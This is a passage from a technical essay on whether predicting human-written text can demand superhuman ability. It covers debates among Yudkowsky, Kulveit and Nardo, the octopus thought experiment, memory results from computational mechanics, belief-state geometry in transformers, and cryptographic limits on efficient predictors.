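A pupil's homework might read 18 + 25 = 33, then 47 + 26 = 63, and then 27 + 35 with the answer not yet filled in. The right answer is 62, but the pupil seems to forget to carry the one, so the ideal predictor favours 52. The predictor has to notice something about the pupil's arithmetic that the pupil has missed, as any good teacher would. Kulveit points out that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to go through the same faulty procedure. That requires recognising the procedure, but not much more skill at arithmetic than the pupil has. Other errors are random, and Kulveit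 thinks a mind that could predict those would resemble one that could predict lottery numbers.

Yudkowsky's favourite example seems to be the invented word. Somebody asks you for random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa" and then a fourth word. He imagines a mind that has perhaps read everything you ever posted on social media and gives that fourth word a 20 per cent probability before you say it. He adds that GPTs are not at this level yet. Such a mind could imitate you very well, and it would obviously not be limited to your intelligence.

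Giving the word a probability of 20 per cent means a loss of about 2.3 bits, while giving it one chance in a million means a loss of about 20 bits. Whether the calibrated ideal predictor could do as well as the mind in Yudkowsky's example depends on where the word came from. If you make up words from sounds you have used before, your old posts contain evidence about it. But if the word depended on chance events in your brain, its true probability given the text is tiny. A predictor that regularly gave 20 per cent to one word in such cases would do worse than the ideal one, because it would nearly always pick the wrong word. In that case, the example requires a predictor that can see into your head. Kulveit, replying to Yudkowsky, places such a mind among "weird and incomprehensible Gods" and says that a predictor with limited resources would be unlikely to use them on text that begins with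 something like "this is a list of random numbers".

Yudkowsky also mentions text that people spent hours or days writing. GPT-4 has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, which he guesses is about 200. For example, it has to predict a rap battle on the fly, even if a person took an hour to write it. Kulveit objects that people can improvise raps, but the point holds for most proofs and novels. However, it applies only to predictors with limited time, and that limit is also a reason they might fail.

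### Chess games typed up by people

Nardo's post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, came out before Yudkowsky's and has a better example. In it, Nardo replies to someone at a housewarming party who thought that a language model can't exceed human abilities because people wrote its training text. On this view, modelling the writers would always be enough. If nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, that genome won't appear on the internet, so the model doesn't need to know it.

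Suppose the internet contains many chess games between two copies of Stockfish, a chess program that is much stronger than any human. People typed up the games, but modelling the typists wouldn't help predict the moves. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would have a lower loss. Nardo concludes that we should think of the whole universe as the author of the text, and that "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard".

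This example is more convincing than the news stories because the text contains nearly everything that matters. The moves so far determine the position on the board, and the program's next move depends on the position and on things like its version and thinking time. A predictor that worked these out could often predict the move with near certainty. Predicting this text well therefore takes deeper chess calculation than any human is capable of, even though people typed it. Nardo says a model has learned chess if either its network contains something that works as a chess engine, or one could easily build an engine from the model by giving it the heading of a Stockfish game and playing whatever move it predicts. The post claims only that the human origin of the text doesn't rule out GPTs learning this, not that they can.

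Still, a perfect predictor of Stockfish's games would play only as well as Stockfish, so its skill is limited by the player it predicts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, asked what would happen to a model trained only on games between people. It would have to model the psychology of someone like Magnus Carlsen, then the best human player, which takes a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would learn to play as humans do, and titotal expected Stockfish to beat it easily.

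Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If many records state the winner first, someone could start a game with "White wins" and have the model continue. In his view, a good enough predictor would then play superhuman chess. For the calibrated ideal predictor, we can calculate what the heading does:

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

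Suppose that in some position people find a brilliant move 10 per cent of the time and win 80 per cent of those games. Otherwise they play an ordinary move and win 40 per cent. The heading raises the probability of the brilliant move from 10 to only 18 per cent, so the predictor will still usually play the ordinary one. But it contains the information that the brilliant move is better, so someone could get stronger play from it by having it predict the chance of winning after each possible move and choosing the move with the highest chance.

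A commenter on Nardo's post suggested a bolder heading, one announcing a thoroughly checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. At the time no such proof existed, and most documents claiming to contain one were worthless. If the population of text includes future documents, and one of them has a correct proof under such a heading, a calibrated ideal predictor would have to give that proof the right probability before anyone had written it. It is hard to see how it could do that without being able to find the proof.

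### Is predicting text harder than being a human?

Kulveit mainly objects to Yudkowsky's remark that it is "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit calls this comparison a type error, a programmer's term for confusing different kinds of things, such as adding a number to a word. Predicting text is a task that one can do better or worse, whereas a human is a system that does many tasks, each at some level. We can compare the two only after saying how well each task has to be done.

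Human brains also predict what the senses will report next, as Astral Codex Ten argued. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which Kulveit's reply cites, discusses this in more detail. Predicting sensory input perfectly would be just as far out of reach, since what we see can depend on anything in the universe. Kulveit mentions a friend who analysed data for the discovery of the Higgs boson. To predict what would appear on the friend's screen, a brain needed to model huge numbers of particle collisions and the detectors that recorded them.

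Text seems harder to predict than the senses if we compare perfect text prediction with what a typical human brain manages, but the senses seem harder if we compare perfect sensory prediction with what GPT-4 manages. It is more sensible to compare predicting what one sees well enough to live as a normal person with predicting text as well as GPT-4 does. People can do the first but not the second, while GPT-4 could do the second but not the first. This doesn't tell us which of them is more intelligent. A phone can easily store a random 50,000-digit number, which hardly anyone could memorise, but people can do many things a phone can't.

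Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He was responding to people who think that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text, and he agreed that the broader comparison Kulveit had attacked would be false. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong. This settles the disagreement about step 5, but not the one about how GPTs think. A reviewer who returned to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in 2024 pointed out that the answer to this second question should depend on whether the tasks are different, not on which is harder, and that seems right. Kulveit adds that limits on data and computation can push a predictor towards either human methods or very unhuman ones.

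Christiano suggested a way to test whether part of a model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human reasoning. One could ask a model directly how a news story will end, or ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, the copied steps are helping. He thought each method was better in some ways. Asking directly can draw on the many things a model has learned about news stories that no person could put into words, but he expected copying people's steps to be more useful for most valuable work. A perfect predictor would gain almost nothing from copying those steps, because it would already have to be smart to predict what the person would write.

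### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano also doubted that we can infer much from a task's difficulty about systems that are nowhere near perfect at it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard method for protecting messages. Perfect play means breaking the encryption and winning every time. In that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if we train a program on it and the program wins 33 per cent of its games, we have learned nothing interesting about its intelligence, because it could do as well by picking moves at random.

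Another reply in the *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thread makes the same point by offering the reader a million dollars to settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem, in the next five minutes. The task is very hard and the reward is large, but the offer doesn't make anyone smarter. Someone answered that he had spent the five minutes in a quiet room and had predicted his own sensory input pretty well. His answer illustrates that predicting text, like predicting sensory input, can have no limit on its difficulty and still be easy most of the time.

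In the encrypted game, unlike in most text, partial progress doesn't help. Knowing a little more number theory won't win you a few more games, because until you break the encryption you might as well guess. With the doctors' case histories, each new pattern the model finds reduces its loss a little, and so does each improvement at chess when the text contains Stockfish's games.

The claim that the lowest possible loss requires superhuman ability is easy to confuse with the claim that a human-level model could still reduce its loss by becoming somewhat more able. Suppose for simplicity that ability is a single number s, that humans are at h, and that L(s) is the lowest loss a predictor of ability s can reach. The first claim is that L(s) is smallest somewhere above h, and the second is that L(s) is already falling at h. In encrypted rock-paper-scissors, the first is true and the second is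 false, because L(s) stays flat until the predictor is able enough to break the encryption. Training makes many small changes that each reduce the loss, so it can't cross a long flat stretch by itself.

A later commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that Yudkowsky had meant the second claim, and that Kulveit had focused too much on the first. This is the most useful way to read the post, and it makes some of the examples much more valuable than others. The invented word and the prime factors mostly support the first claim. The case histories, the chess games and at least some results sections support the second claim, which is enough on its own to refute the idea that the human origin of text imposes a ceiling.

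The second claim doesn't specify how much a model would gain. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Training gives "rainy" and "capital" just as much weight as the last word, "Kenya", which people think of as the one that tests knowledge. Mastering the rare, difficult derivations mentioned earlier would reduce the loss by about ten bits per million tokens. Learning more place names, brand names and turns of phrase might reduce it by a thousand, and training will normally favour these as long as there are any left to learn. A model with a limited size and a limited supply of text may never learn the derivations, although that would lower its loss.

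### The octopus and the bear

All these examples assume that predicting text well requires knowing something about the world behind it. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, challenges the idea that a system could learn this from text alone. The paper defines form as what we can observe of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers want to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. It argues that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

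In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and doesn't know any English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict quite accurately how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a catapult that throws coconuts, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can get away with replying that the catapult is a great idea. Finally, A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with only some sticks, and the octopus can't help.

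Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its continuations were no help either. Today's models give sensible advice, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the web contains a lot of advice about bears, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. The general point still holds if we replace the bear with something nobody has written about.

The octopus fails because its predictions are bad in new situations, so the story is only a weak objection to the argument about perfect prediction. An octopus that gave the true probabilities for B's messages would also give them for B's reply about the bear. If it sampled its answer from those probabilities, A would get as much help on average as B would have given. Bender and Koller therefore share Yudkowsky's assumption that predicting people in new situations requires knowledge of the things they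 talk about. His conclusion that a perfect predictor would have such knowledge is compatible with their conclusion that a system which only ever sees text won't become a perfect predictor.

A proof by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen shows that text can contain more information about meaning than the octopus story suggests. Their paper *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) is about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". Their ideal language model has learned the true probabilities, like the calibrated ideal predictor. They ask whether someone with only those probabilities could work out which sentences entail which.

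The answer depends on how people choose what to say. In the simplest case, speakers pick true sentences at random. Then "Rex is a poodle. Rex is a dog." is exactly as common as "Rex is a poodle. Rex is a poodle.", because whenever the first sentence is true, so is the second. "Rex is a poodle. Rex is asleep." is rarer, because Rex can be a poodle without being asleep. By comparing such frequencies, one could discover from text alone which sentences entail which.

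Real people don't talk like this. The philosopher Paul Grice described cooperative speakers as people who say what is true and informative and don't go on for longer than necessary. Merrill and colleagues model speakers who weigh the information in another sentence against the effort of saying it. For such speakers, adding "Rex is a dog" after "Rex is a poodle" is as pointless as saying "Rex is a dog" twice. If x entails y, this gives

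P(y | x) / P(stop | x) = P(y | y) / P(stop | y)

where "stop" means that the speaker says nothing more. If y would be news to someone who has just heard x, the two sides generally differ. The researchers also trained small models on text from artificial speakers who follow these rules, and could read off entailments from the models' predictions.

This is a real but limited reply to the claim that form contains nothing about meaning. Entailments connect sentences with each other, so someone could know all of them and still not recognise a bear. The test also relies on the probabilities of sentences that people hardly ever say, such as pointless repetitions, and a model could get these wrong and still have a very low average loss. It also depends on the assumption about speakers. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar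 test on real language models. It identified entailments between natural sentences clearly better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. They suggest that people are more redundant than the theory assumed, for instance because they often spell out what follows from something they have just said.

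## Mathematical results on memory: why predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Many examples in the previous section depend on the same difference between a writer and a reader. A detective novelist knows from the first page who the murderer is, so every sentence only has to fit that one plan. The reader has to keep several suspects in mind and revise how likely each one is as the clues come in. Computational mechanics, which studies how much memory it takes to produce or predict a sequence, makes this difference precise. Researchers have proved that predicting some very simple sources exactly takes more memory than producing their output, and in some cases infinitely more.

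### Keeping track of a hidden state

These proofs are about hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of a fixed set of states. At each step it writes a symbol and then stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but never the states. People are far more complicated, but Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could represent any source of text.

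An observer who knows the model's rules can keep a probability for each state it might be in. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state. After each new symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

new P(j) = Σᵢ P(i) × P(write x and go to j | i) / P(x)

Here P(i) is the old probability of state i, and P(x) is the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it.

One example is a source with two states, A and B. In A it writes a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either writes a 1 and stays, or writes a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. Anyone could run this source with a coin and a note of the current state.

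An observer who has just seen a 0 knows that the source is in A. The next digit is certain to be a 1, and after it A and B are equally likely. Suppose that another 1 follows. There are three ways this could have happened, each with a probability of one quarter. The source was in A and stayed there, it was in A and moved to B, or it was in B and stayed there. Two of the three leave it in B, so the probability of B is now 2/3. In general, if the probability of B was b, seeing a 1 changes it to 1/(2 − b). After a 0 and then n ones, this gives

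P(source is in B) = n/(n + 1)

P(next digit is 0) = n/(2(n + 1))

The chance of a 0 is zero right after a 0, then 25 per cent after one 1, 33 per cent after two and 37.5 per cent after three. It keeps rising towards 50 per cent with each further 1, so it never repeats within a run. An exact predictor therefore has to track the number of 1s since the last 0, however large that number gets. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analysed the same source with the digits 0 and 1 swapped and proved that its exact predictor needs infinitely many memory states, although the source itself needs only two.

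Even with unlimited memory, the observer predicts less well than someone who knows the source's current state. Knowing the state leaves no uncertainty about the next digit in A and one bit of uncertainty in B. The source spends half its time in each state, so the average loss is 0.5 bits per digit. The calibrated ideal predictor, which sees only the digits, averages 0.68 bits. The difference comes entirely from information that can't be recovered from the digits, so no amount of intelligence would remove it.

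### Causal states and the cost of memory

In the example above, everything before the last 0 doesn't affect the probabilities of what comes next, so a predictor can discard it. In computational mechanics, two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if every possible future has the same probability after either one. An exact predictor that reads each symbol once has to store the current causal state, but nothing else about the past. The two-state source has one causal state for each possible number of ones since the last 0.

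The *statistical complexity* of a source is the entropy of its causal states, which is the average number of bits needed to record the current state. It can be finite even with infinitely many causal states, because rare ones add little to the average. Long runs of ones are rare in the example, and the formula in Marzen and Crutchfield's paper gives a statistical complexity of about 2.71 bits. The generator spends half its time in each of its two states, so recording its state takes 1 bit.

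The *generative complexity* is the smallest such entropy among all hidden Markov models that produce the same output. It can't exceed the statistical complexity, because any exact predictor can also generate the output by drawing each symbol from its predicted probabilities and then updating its memory as if it had read that symbol. Generative complexity is much harder to calculate than statistical complexity, and *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) notes that there is no systematic way to find it.

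*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) calculates the least memory needed to generate a sequence of two symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The paper introduces the problem with a mouse running from a fox, where the question is whether the mouse needs less memory to produce its path than the fox needs to predict it.

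One example is the perturbed coin, which shows a different face from last time with probability p. At p = 0.45, an exact predictor has to give heads a probability of 0.55 after heads and 0.45 after tails, so it must always remember the last flip. Both faces are equally common, so this takes 1 bit of memory.

Wolfgang Löhr had found a generator that needs less memory. After each flip, it randomly selects how to produce the next one. With probability 0.1, it will repeat the face it has just shown. Otherwise it will toss a fair coin, so it doesn't need to store the last flip. Repeats then happen with the required probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The generator has three states, "heads next", "fair toss next" and "tails next", with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Their entropy is about 0.57 bits. A predictor can't save memory this way, because it has to give the right probability after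 every flip and has no access to the generator's selection.

Ruebeck and colleagues proved that Löhr's generator is not the smallest. At p = 0.45, their formulas give a two-state generator that is in one state ten elevenths of the time and needs about 0.44 bits of memory. Predicting any perturbed coin except the fair one takes 1 bit, but the memory saved by generating it instead depends on p. In the earlier example, people inventing coin flips repeat the previous outcome one time in four, so their flips are a perturbed coin with p = 0.75. Generating those flips takes 0.92 bits, only slightly less than predicting them.

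The gap in memory between the exact predictor and the smallest generator is largest when the coin is nearly fair, which is also when exact prediction is least useful. At p = 0.45, a predictor with no memory that always assigns a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per flip. Storing the last flip reduces the loss to 0.993 bits. The exact predictor therefore uses more than twice as much memory as the smallest generator to save less than a hundredth of a bit per flip.

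Some sources take no more memory to predict than to produce. Independent coin flips take no memory for either, whether or not the coin is fair. A source that repeats the days of the week in order takes about 2.8 bits for either, because both the writer and the predictor have to know what day it is.

### Finite generators with endlessly detailed predictors

The causal states of the two-state source are at least easy to list. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) studies generators that have only a few states themselves but so many causal states that even an infinite list would leave some out. Their statistical complexity is infinite. The problem goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician David Blackwell showed that even calculating the entropy of such a simple source requires tracking infinitely many belief states.

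One family of their examples has three states and three symbols. Each state produces one symbol more often than the others, and the generator moves between the states at random. An observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point according to a fixed rule. Over a long text, the points often form a fractal, a pattern with more detail at every magnification. An exact predictor has to distinguish all of these points, while the generator only has to store which of the three states it is in.

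As with the perturbed coin, the extra memory may be worth very little. If the states in this family have no favourite symbols, the output is the same as rolls of a fair three-sided die, and prediction takes no memory. If they have even a very slight preference, exact prediction can require infinite memory, although the output is still almost completely random. Jurgens and Crutchfield also describe a two-state generator that gives an observer infinitely many different belief states but produces nothing except fair coin flips. Someone could track its hidden state in endless detail and predict no better than a person who just says "one half" every time. (This source has only one causal state, which is why causal states are a better measure of what a predictor needs than belief states are.)

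The paper also measures how quickly the memory grows as the predictor records its belief more precisely. For a generator with N states, each halving of the rounding error adds at most about N − 1 bits, or two bits for a three-state source. That source's predictor needs infinite memory only because exact prediction allows no rounding.

### The low cost of approximate prediction

A small amount of memory is nearly enough for the two-state source too. Without any memory, the best possible loss is 0.811 bits per digit. Remembering only whether the last digit was a 0 lowers it to 0.689, and exact prediction lowers it to 0.678. A predictor that counts ones up to nine and treats all longer runs alike needs eleven memory states, and its loss is within a millionth of a bit per digit of the exact predictor's. Marzen and Crutchfield likewise conclude that a source that depends on only a limited number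 of past symbols approximates this one well.

This works because similar beliefs lead to similar predictions about everything that comes later, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) proves that a predictor can also round its belief after every symbol without the errors building up, because each new observation reduces the effect of earlier rounding. The proof covers hidden Markov models that have finitely many states and can move from any state to any other in one step. For these models, the number of bits needed for an error of at most ε grows only like log(1/ε), however far ahead the predictor has to look.

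The main example is an alarm with a quiet state and a busy one. It goes off in 10 per cent of steps when quiet and 90 per cent when busy, and at each step it has a one in five chance of changing state. A predictor with 29 memory states, or about five bits, can give the probability of any future event to within about 10 per cent of its true value. The event could be the alarm going off at the next step, or at least once in the next thousand steps.

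Feng and Meng also found a case where generating takes *more* memory than predicting. When a language model writes, its memory depends only on the text, so it has no private state like the one in Löhr's generator. Each prediction is slightly wrong, and the errors add up over a long continuation. For the alarm, their method uses 257 memory states to keep the probability of every 100-step continuation within about 10 per cent of its true value, and 3,139 states for 10,000 steps. In general, the number of bits of memory for T steps with error tolerance ε grows like log(T/ε). If the generator can privately pick a hidden state at the start and then follow the alarm's original rules, 31 states are enough for any length.

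So something with a hidden state of its own can write using little memory, but a predictor that writes needs more. A novelist can decide who the murderer is and write accordingly, but a calibrated ideal predictor generating a detective story one token at a time has to keep track of every possible murderer, each with the right probability, until the text rules them out.

The memory required no longer grows with length if we allow a fixed error per token, as average log loss does. A model can then have a low average loss even if its memory is too small to keep the total error low over a long continuation.

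### Memory, real writers and intelligence

The theorems compare a predictor with the smallest possible generator of a text, but real writers are not minimal generators. Most of what a person knows never affects a given piece of writing, and a predictor can leave it out. For example, someone could call out coin flips while planning a dinner party in detail, and a predictor of the flips would not need to know anything about the party. Predicting a particular person's emails may therefore take much less memory than being that person, although predicting them exactly can never take less memory than the smallest program-like source of identical emails.

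The need to consider many possibilities at once does carry over to people. Suppose a plot depends on twenty yes-or-no facts that the author has decided and the reader doesn't know. The author has to remember one combination, which takes 20 bits. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and in the worst case an exact predictor needs a separate probability for each. If the facts are independent and the text never links them, twenty probabilities are enough. But a good detective story has many clues such as "either the gardener lied or the clock was slow", which link facts so that the predictor can no longer treat them separately.

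Tracking more probabilities doesn't necessarily take more intelligence. The exact predictor for the two-state source is only a counter with a simple formula, and a child with enough paper could do the calculation. Its infinite memory doesn't enable it to reason about anything else. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky's. They prove that a predictor may need something the writer doesn't have, in this case a more detailed record of its own uncertainty. This refutes the idea that a model of text never has to be more complex than the text's source.

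The results also assume that the predictor reads each symbol once and can then use only what it remembers. Today's language models can usually look back at the earlier text, so they could recount the ones each time instead of remembering the total. This replaces the need for memory with a need for computation, which can be a much more serious obstacle.

### Belief states inside transformers

These theorems don't guarantee that training will produce a model that tracks hidden states. Shai and colleagues tested whether it does. They note that Sutskever's remark about understanding the reality behind a token expresses a natural but informal intuition. They use computational mechanics to define more exactly what to look for. A good predictor has to learn how a source works and also infer which state the source is currently in.

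The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on text from simple hidden Markov models, without showing them the hidden states. For each position in a text, a transformer holds a list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update one after another. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for every possible input, then looked for a linear formula to recover it from the activations.

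For a source from the three-state family described above, the correct beliefs form a fractal in a triangle. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's 64 activations, where it appeared gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the formula could no longer reproduce the pattern, so the match wasn't just an effect of fitting 64 numbers to a shape.

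Another source tests whether the network keeps information that doesn't help predict the next symbol. It produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats this forever. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it to predict the third. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network had learned to keep information for later, even though its training scored only its predictions of the next symbol.

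A transformer can't carry out the Bayesian update one symbol at a time, since each layer processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer approximates the update instead. Its attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier positions, starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. The corrections shrink with distance. In one example, a symbol's influence falls to 55 per cent of its previous value with each step further back. The result is a different fractal from the correct one, because a real Bayesian update doesn't treat symbols separately. The next part of the network converts it into something close to the correct beliefs. The researchers predicted many details of this procedure from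 the equations before checking them in the trained network, which is much stronger evidence of belief updating than the fractal alone.

These networks had trained only on the source in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each text they were given was 20,000 letters long, with stretches such as "F Q V F Q", and was generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models had to work out the rules from the text, and their predictions usually stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. From then on, a linear formula could recover the correct belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the source and the model.

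When the researchers also changed the activations to correspond to a different belief, the models' predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. This suggests that the models use the information and don't merely contain it. The evidence is less clear for information that only matters later, because a belief state also determines the next-letter probabilities, and changing one usually changes the other.

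The models' predictions were less impressive than their internal representations. On the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B was about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last four to eleven letters. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, was sometimes no better than a predictor that uses only the last letter. Balcells and colleagues deliberately chose sources that language models can predict well, so we can't infer from the results how often models track hidden states in general.

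All three studies used sources simple enough for the researchers to calculate the correct beliefs. Nobody can do this for a human author, whose hidden state includes everything they know and intend that might affect the text. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language, the full belief state would need more numbers than a transformer has room for, so a model would have to compress it. It would first drop the distinctions that do least to reduce the loss, including those that matter in only a few documents.

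## Mathematical results on computation: hashes, ciphertexts and factorizations

Predicting the simple sources in the previous section exactly takes memory, but only a little arithmetic after each symbol. Other texts, such as Yudkowsky's example of a product followed by its prime factors, are hard to predict because of the arithmetic required. If the usual assumptions of cryptography are true, anyone with a laptop can write a page that no feasible program could predict well.

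### A number followed by its prime factors

Suppose a page contains a line of the form "N = p × q", where p and q are random 1,024-bit primes (about 308 digits each) and p is the smaller. To write the line, a program tests random numbers of this size until it finds two primes, then multiplies them. This is quick because about one in 710 of these numbers is prime and primality tests are fast.

There are about 2^1013.5 primes of this size, so the entropy of the line is about 2,026 bits. The calibrated ideal predictor incurs all of this loss on N. Since N has only one pair of prime factors, it then predicts p and q with certainty, and they add nothing to the loss.

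An efficient predictor loses only about 20 bits more than the ideal predictor on N, even if it treats N as a random odd number of the right size. But if it can't work out anything about p from N, it loses about 1,000 bits on p. It loses nothing on q, because q is N divided by p.

A predictor that uses more number theory can halve that loss. In 1996 the cryptographer Don Coppersmith published a fast method for calculating the second half of p's digits from N and the first half. With this method, the loss on p is about 500 bits, all of it on the first half. Nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to avoid most of that remaining loss.

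If a predictor gave the correct p a probability of 2^−k, its loss on p would be k bits, and someone could expect to find the factors by sampling about 2^k continuations and checking each one by multiplication. With k = 20, this would take about a million samples, so factoring would be easy. If factoring N is infeasible, k must be too large for such a search, so the loss must be substantial, though not necessarily 500 bits.

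If the writer puts the primes first, as in "p × q = N", the excess loss almost disappears because the predictor no longer has to factor N. An efficient predictor has about the same loss on the two primes as the ideal one, and can then compute N by multiplying them.

### Hashes and short passwords

Multiplying two random primes is the best-known candidate for a one-way function. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute, but every efficient program given f(x) for a random x almost always fails to find an input that produces f(x). For inputs of length n, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and "almost always" means that the chance of success shrinks faster than 1/n^k for every fixed k.

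Hash functions are another candidate. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random, and nobody knows a way to recover an unknown input much faster than trying the possibilities. Suppose a page shows the hash of a random 128-bit string, followed by the string. There are only 2^128 possible strings, so the calibrated ideal predictor loses 128 bits on the hash and nothing on the string. An efficient predictor loses all 256 bits on the hash. If it has time for a trillion attempts, it loses another 88 bits on the string, because it can find the last 40 bits by search only after it has seen the first 88.

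Suppose the hidden string is a random password of eight lowercase letters. There are 26⁸ such passwords, or about 2 × 10¹¹, and a program that computes ten billion hashes per second can try them all in 21 seconds. A predictor with that much time can rule out passwords as the hash appears, so it matches the ideal predictor, losing only about 38 bits on the hash and nothing on the password. A predictor without time for this search loses 256 bits on the hash and another 38 on the password.

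The search takes no insight. Whether the best efficient predictor can find the password depends only on how much computation we allow it, and a brilliant predictor with less computation would do worse than a simple program with more.

### Ciphertext and Yao's theorem

Encrypted text can create a much larger gap. Suppose someone writes an English email of 10,000 characters, stores each character in eight bits, encrypts the email with a random 128-bit key and posts only the ciphertext. At Shannon's rough figure of one bit per letter, the email has an entropy of about 10,000 bits, and the key adds 128. After about 20 characters, normally only one of the possible keys would turn the ciphertext into English. From then on, the calibrated ideal predictor has in effect identified the key and predicts the ciphertext as well as it would predict the email. Its total loss is about 10,100 bits, compared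 with 80,000 for an efficient predictor that can't break the cipher.

Changing the order helps less here than it did with the primes. If the page shows the original email before the ciphertext, the ideal predictor loses only 128 bits on the ciphertext, but an efficient one still loses 80,000, because a good cipher protects the key even from someone who knows the message. The excess disappears only if the page also shows the key before the ciphertext.

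Andrew Yao proved a theorem in 1982 that connects finding slight regularities in the ciphertext to tests for randomness. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) explains that if an efficient test can tell a source's output from coin flips, then an efficient program can predict some bit of that output better than chance.

The proof shows how to build the predictor. Suppose a test accepts 60 per cent of the source's 1,000-bit strings but only 40 per cent of strings of coin flips. If the first i bits of a string come from the source and the rest are coin flips, the acceptance rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent as i goes from 0 to 1,000, so at least one step must raise it by 0.02 percentage points or more. To predict the source's bit at that step, the program takes the source's earlier bits, guesses the next one at random, fills in the rest with coin flips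 and runs the test. If the test accepts the string, the program keeps its guess; otherwise it predicts the other value. The program is right at least 50.02 per cent of the time.

Conversely, any program that predicts the bits better than chance is itself a test, because it would do no better than chance on coin flips. A source is therefore pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish its output from fair coin flips, exactly when no efficient program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance.

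### What efficient models cannot reproduce

In 2021, Lin and colleagues generalized this kind of example. They showed that models that calculate each next-token probability efficiently can't match a source whose true probabilities are hard to calculate.

Cao and Vempala give a simple version for factoring in an appendix. Their texts have the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", with two random primes of n/4 digits in a text of length n. They assume that, once the numbers are long enough, every efficient algorithm factors such products at most 1 per cent of the time. An ordinary program can produce exactly the right distribution by choosing the primes first and then writing the whole line. For long enough numbers, an efficient language model that writes from left to right will produce a distribution at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the right one, on a scale from 0 for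 identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no texts in common.

The result doesn't specify how long the numbers have to be. A computer could easily complete the example in the paper's introduction, "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", by trying at most about 20,000 primes.

Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, characterise all the sources that an efficient program can imitate one token at a time. The programs choose each token using only the text so far and fresh random numbers, as ordinary language models do. Unlike the models Lin and colleagues considered, these programs don't need to be able to compute the probabilities they sample from, so the limits cover more kinds of model.

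The theorem uses *next-block pseudoentropy*, which measures how unpredictable each token looks to an efficient observer. Suppose we replace the real next token with a more random one, and no efficient program can distinguish the two given the text so far. The real token then has at least as much pseudoentropy as the replacement has entropy. The next-block pseudoentropy of the text is the sum of the tokens' pseudoentropies over all positions. For the million pseudorandom bits in the earlier example, the true entropy is at most the length of the seed, but the next-block pseudoentropy is about a million bits.

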